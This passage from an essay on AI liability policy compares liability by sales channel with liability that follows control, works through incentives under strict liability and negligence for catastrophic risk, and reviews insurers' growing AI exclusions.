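| Effect on the developer of spending the $30 million | Saves $20 million | Loses $30 million | Saves $20 million |

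Selling through the reseller leaves $95 million unpaid and removes the developer's financial reason to make the model safer. The reseller would not pay for the safety work either, because it would still lose everything it had even if the harm fell to $50 million.

A milder law might keep the developer liable in both cases but increase its liability by 10 percent for direct sales. The developer would pay $110 million a year if it sold directly and $100 million if it sold through a reseller. It would therefore save money by paying a reseller any amount less than $10 million a year, even if the reseller did nothing for safety.

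One argument for greater liability is that direct sale removes intermediaries, some of whom make products safer. A therapist who recommends a chatbot to a patient might notice that it is making the patient worse, much as a doctor watches for a drug's side effects. But most resellers don't monitor their customers this way. If a use is dangerous enough to need professional supervision, a legislature should require that supervision, as it does for prescription drugs, and not just make direct sale more expensive.

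The law already makes a manufacturer that sells direct liable for mistakes in selling the product as well as in making it. That is fair, because the manufacturer keeps the profit a retailer would have earned. But that profit doesn't justify further liability, which would make the manufacturer pay twice for the same mistakes.

### Liability that follows control

A better rule would make each firm liable for the decisions it controls. The developer would be liable for the model, however it reached the user, and the app's maker would be liable for the app. The component supplier rule and parts of the European Union's directive already come close to this.

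In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) would also ask what kind of risk is involved, who can reduce it and who can insure it before holding a business liable for accidents that happen even when everyone is careful. He does not ask who made the sale. He would not impose this liability for AI financial advice, because the remaining risk there is that the whole market falls. The adviser cannot control that, and so many customers would lose money at once that nobody could insure against it.

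Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, also reject a single rule for all AI. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or new legislation, depending on the use and the type of harm. Sharkey had already suggested in 2024 that product liability should be only part of the system, alongside safety reviews before release.

Control is harder to prove than a sale. A receipt shows who sold a subscription, but a court may need experts to decide whether a dangerous answer came from the model or from an app maker's instructions. Victims should not have to settle that question before recovering anything, so a rule based on control would work best alongside joint and several liability.

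Developers might also try to escape liability by giving up control. A company that publishes its model's weights can no longer fix the copies, but it controlled whether to publish the weights. A court should therefore consider how much control the developer had when it released the model, as well as how much it had when the injury happened.

### Harm larger than the developer can pay for

No liability rule works well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that damages cannot give a company a financial reason to prevent losses beyond that amount. This applies to a large developer that might cause a catastrophe as well as to a small reseller.

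Ramakrishnan argues that negligence handles the problem better than strict liability. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2 percent risk of causing a $200 billion catastrophe if it does nothing, and it can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns below are calculated from his figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Expected harm to the public | Expected loss to the developer under strict liability |
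|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for the public. But under strict liability the developer can lose no more than its $5 billion, so the basic programme is cheapest for it, at $60 million including the expected loss. The advanced programme would cost it $75 million and the comprehensive one $205 million.

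Now suppose the developer is liable only for negligence, and a court would accept the advanced programme as reasonable care. The developer could then avoid all liability by spending $50 million, so it would choose the advanced programme over the basic one. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument.

He says negligence would also give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive programme, but on these numbers the incentive is too small. If the court required that programme, which would be sensible given how much harm it prevents, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid liability. Choosing the basic programme and risking bankruptcy would cost it only $60 million. Negligence therefore helps most when the court requires less than the public needs. The threat of damages would not lead the company to do more, though its reputation and the directors' own interests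 might.

Weil proposes a different solution in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). He would change the law so that people could sue over disasters that were "nearly catastrophic", while the developer still has money. If an agent did $10 million of damage to a hospital, and the same failure had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a $500 billion disaster, the expected cost of that disaster would be $500 million, which a court could add to the award as punitive damages. But somebody has to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance, and a mistake could make the award ten times too large or too small. Courts also normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct. And some catastrophes may happen without a smaller disaster first.

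Ramakrishnan concludes that governments need to require safety work before harm happens. He also worries that a developer facing ruin after one disaster might take even bigger risks to try to earn enough to survive. For harm on this scale, safety rules would do more than any change in who pays afterwards, and they should apply whether a model is available to the public, a few businesses or only the developer's own staff.

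### Whether insurers will cover AI

Insurance could pay for some of the losses that companies cannot. It could also make companies safer if insurers charged careless ones more. But in July 2026, *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported that insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks. *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported that by November exclusions were spreading through general liability policies and policies that cover professional mistakes, and that most affected businesses had not checked their cover.

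Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, described the insurance market in September as split over how to treat AI, with most insurers' policies not mentioning it. A business with such a policy may be covered, but it may have to fight its insurer to find out. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" and called for a more nuanced approach (Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the new exclusions mean.

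These reports are mostly about businesses that use AI, so they are weak evidence of whether developers can get insurance. But they are relevant to whether liability should depend on the sales channel or on control. If app makers and resellers are losing their cover, more of them will be like the reseller with $5 million, and a law that sent victims to them for compensation would leave more people uncompensated. The largest developers can pay ordinary claims from their own funds. Ramakrishnan thinks a general-purpose model is difficult to insure in any case, because people can misuse it in so many ways.

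Nuclear power offers a possible model for handling the largest losses. According to Kierans and colleagues, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the liability of American nuclear operators at the maximum insurance available to the industry. Victims can expect to receive that money quickly, but somebody else has to bear any losses above the cap. Ball suggests that a collective scheme like this might suit catastrophic AI risks once people understand them better.

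A legislature could require smaller developers that sell directly to consumers to carry enough insurance to cover ordinary injuries, as most states require of drivers. This would protect users when a developer could not pay a judgment. The requirement should also cover small app makers, which may be just as unable to pay. But if insurers refused to sell the policies, the requirement would keep small firms out of the market and leave consumers with the few developers rich enough to insure themselves.
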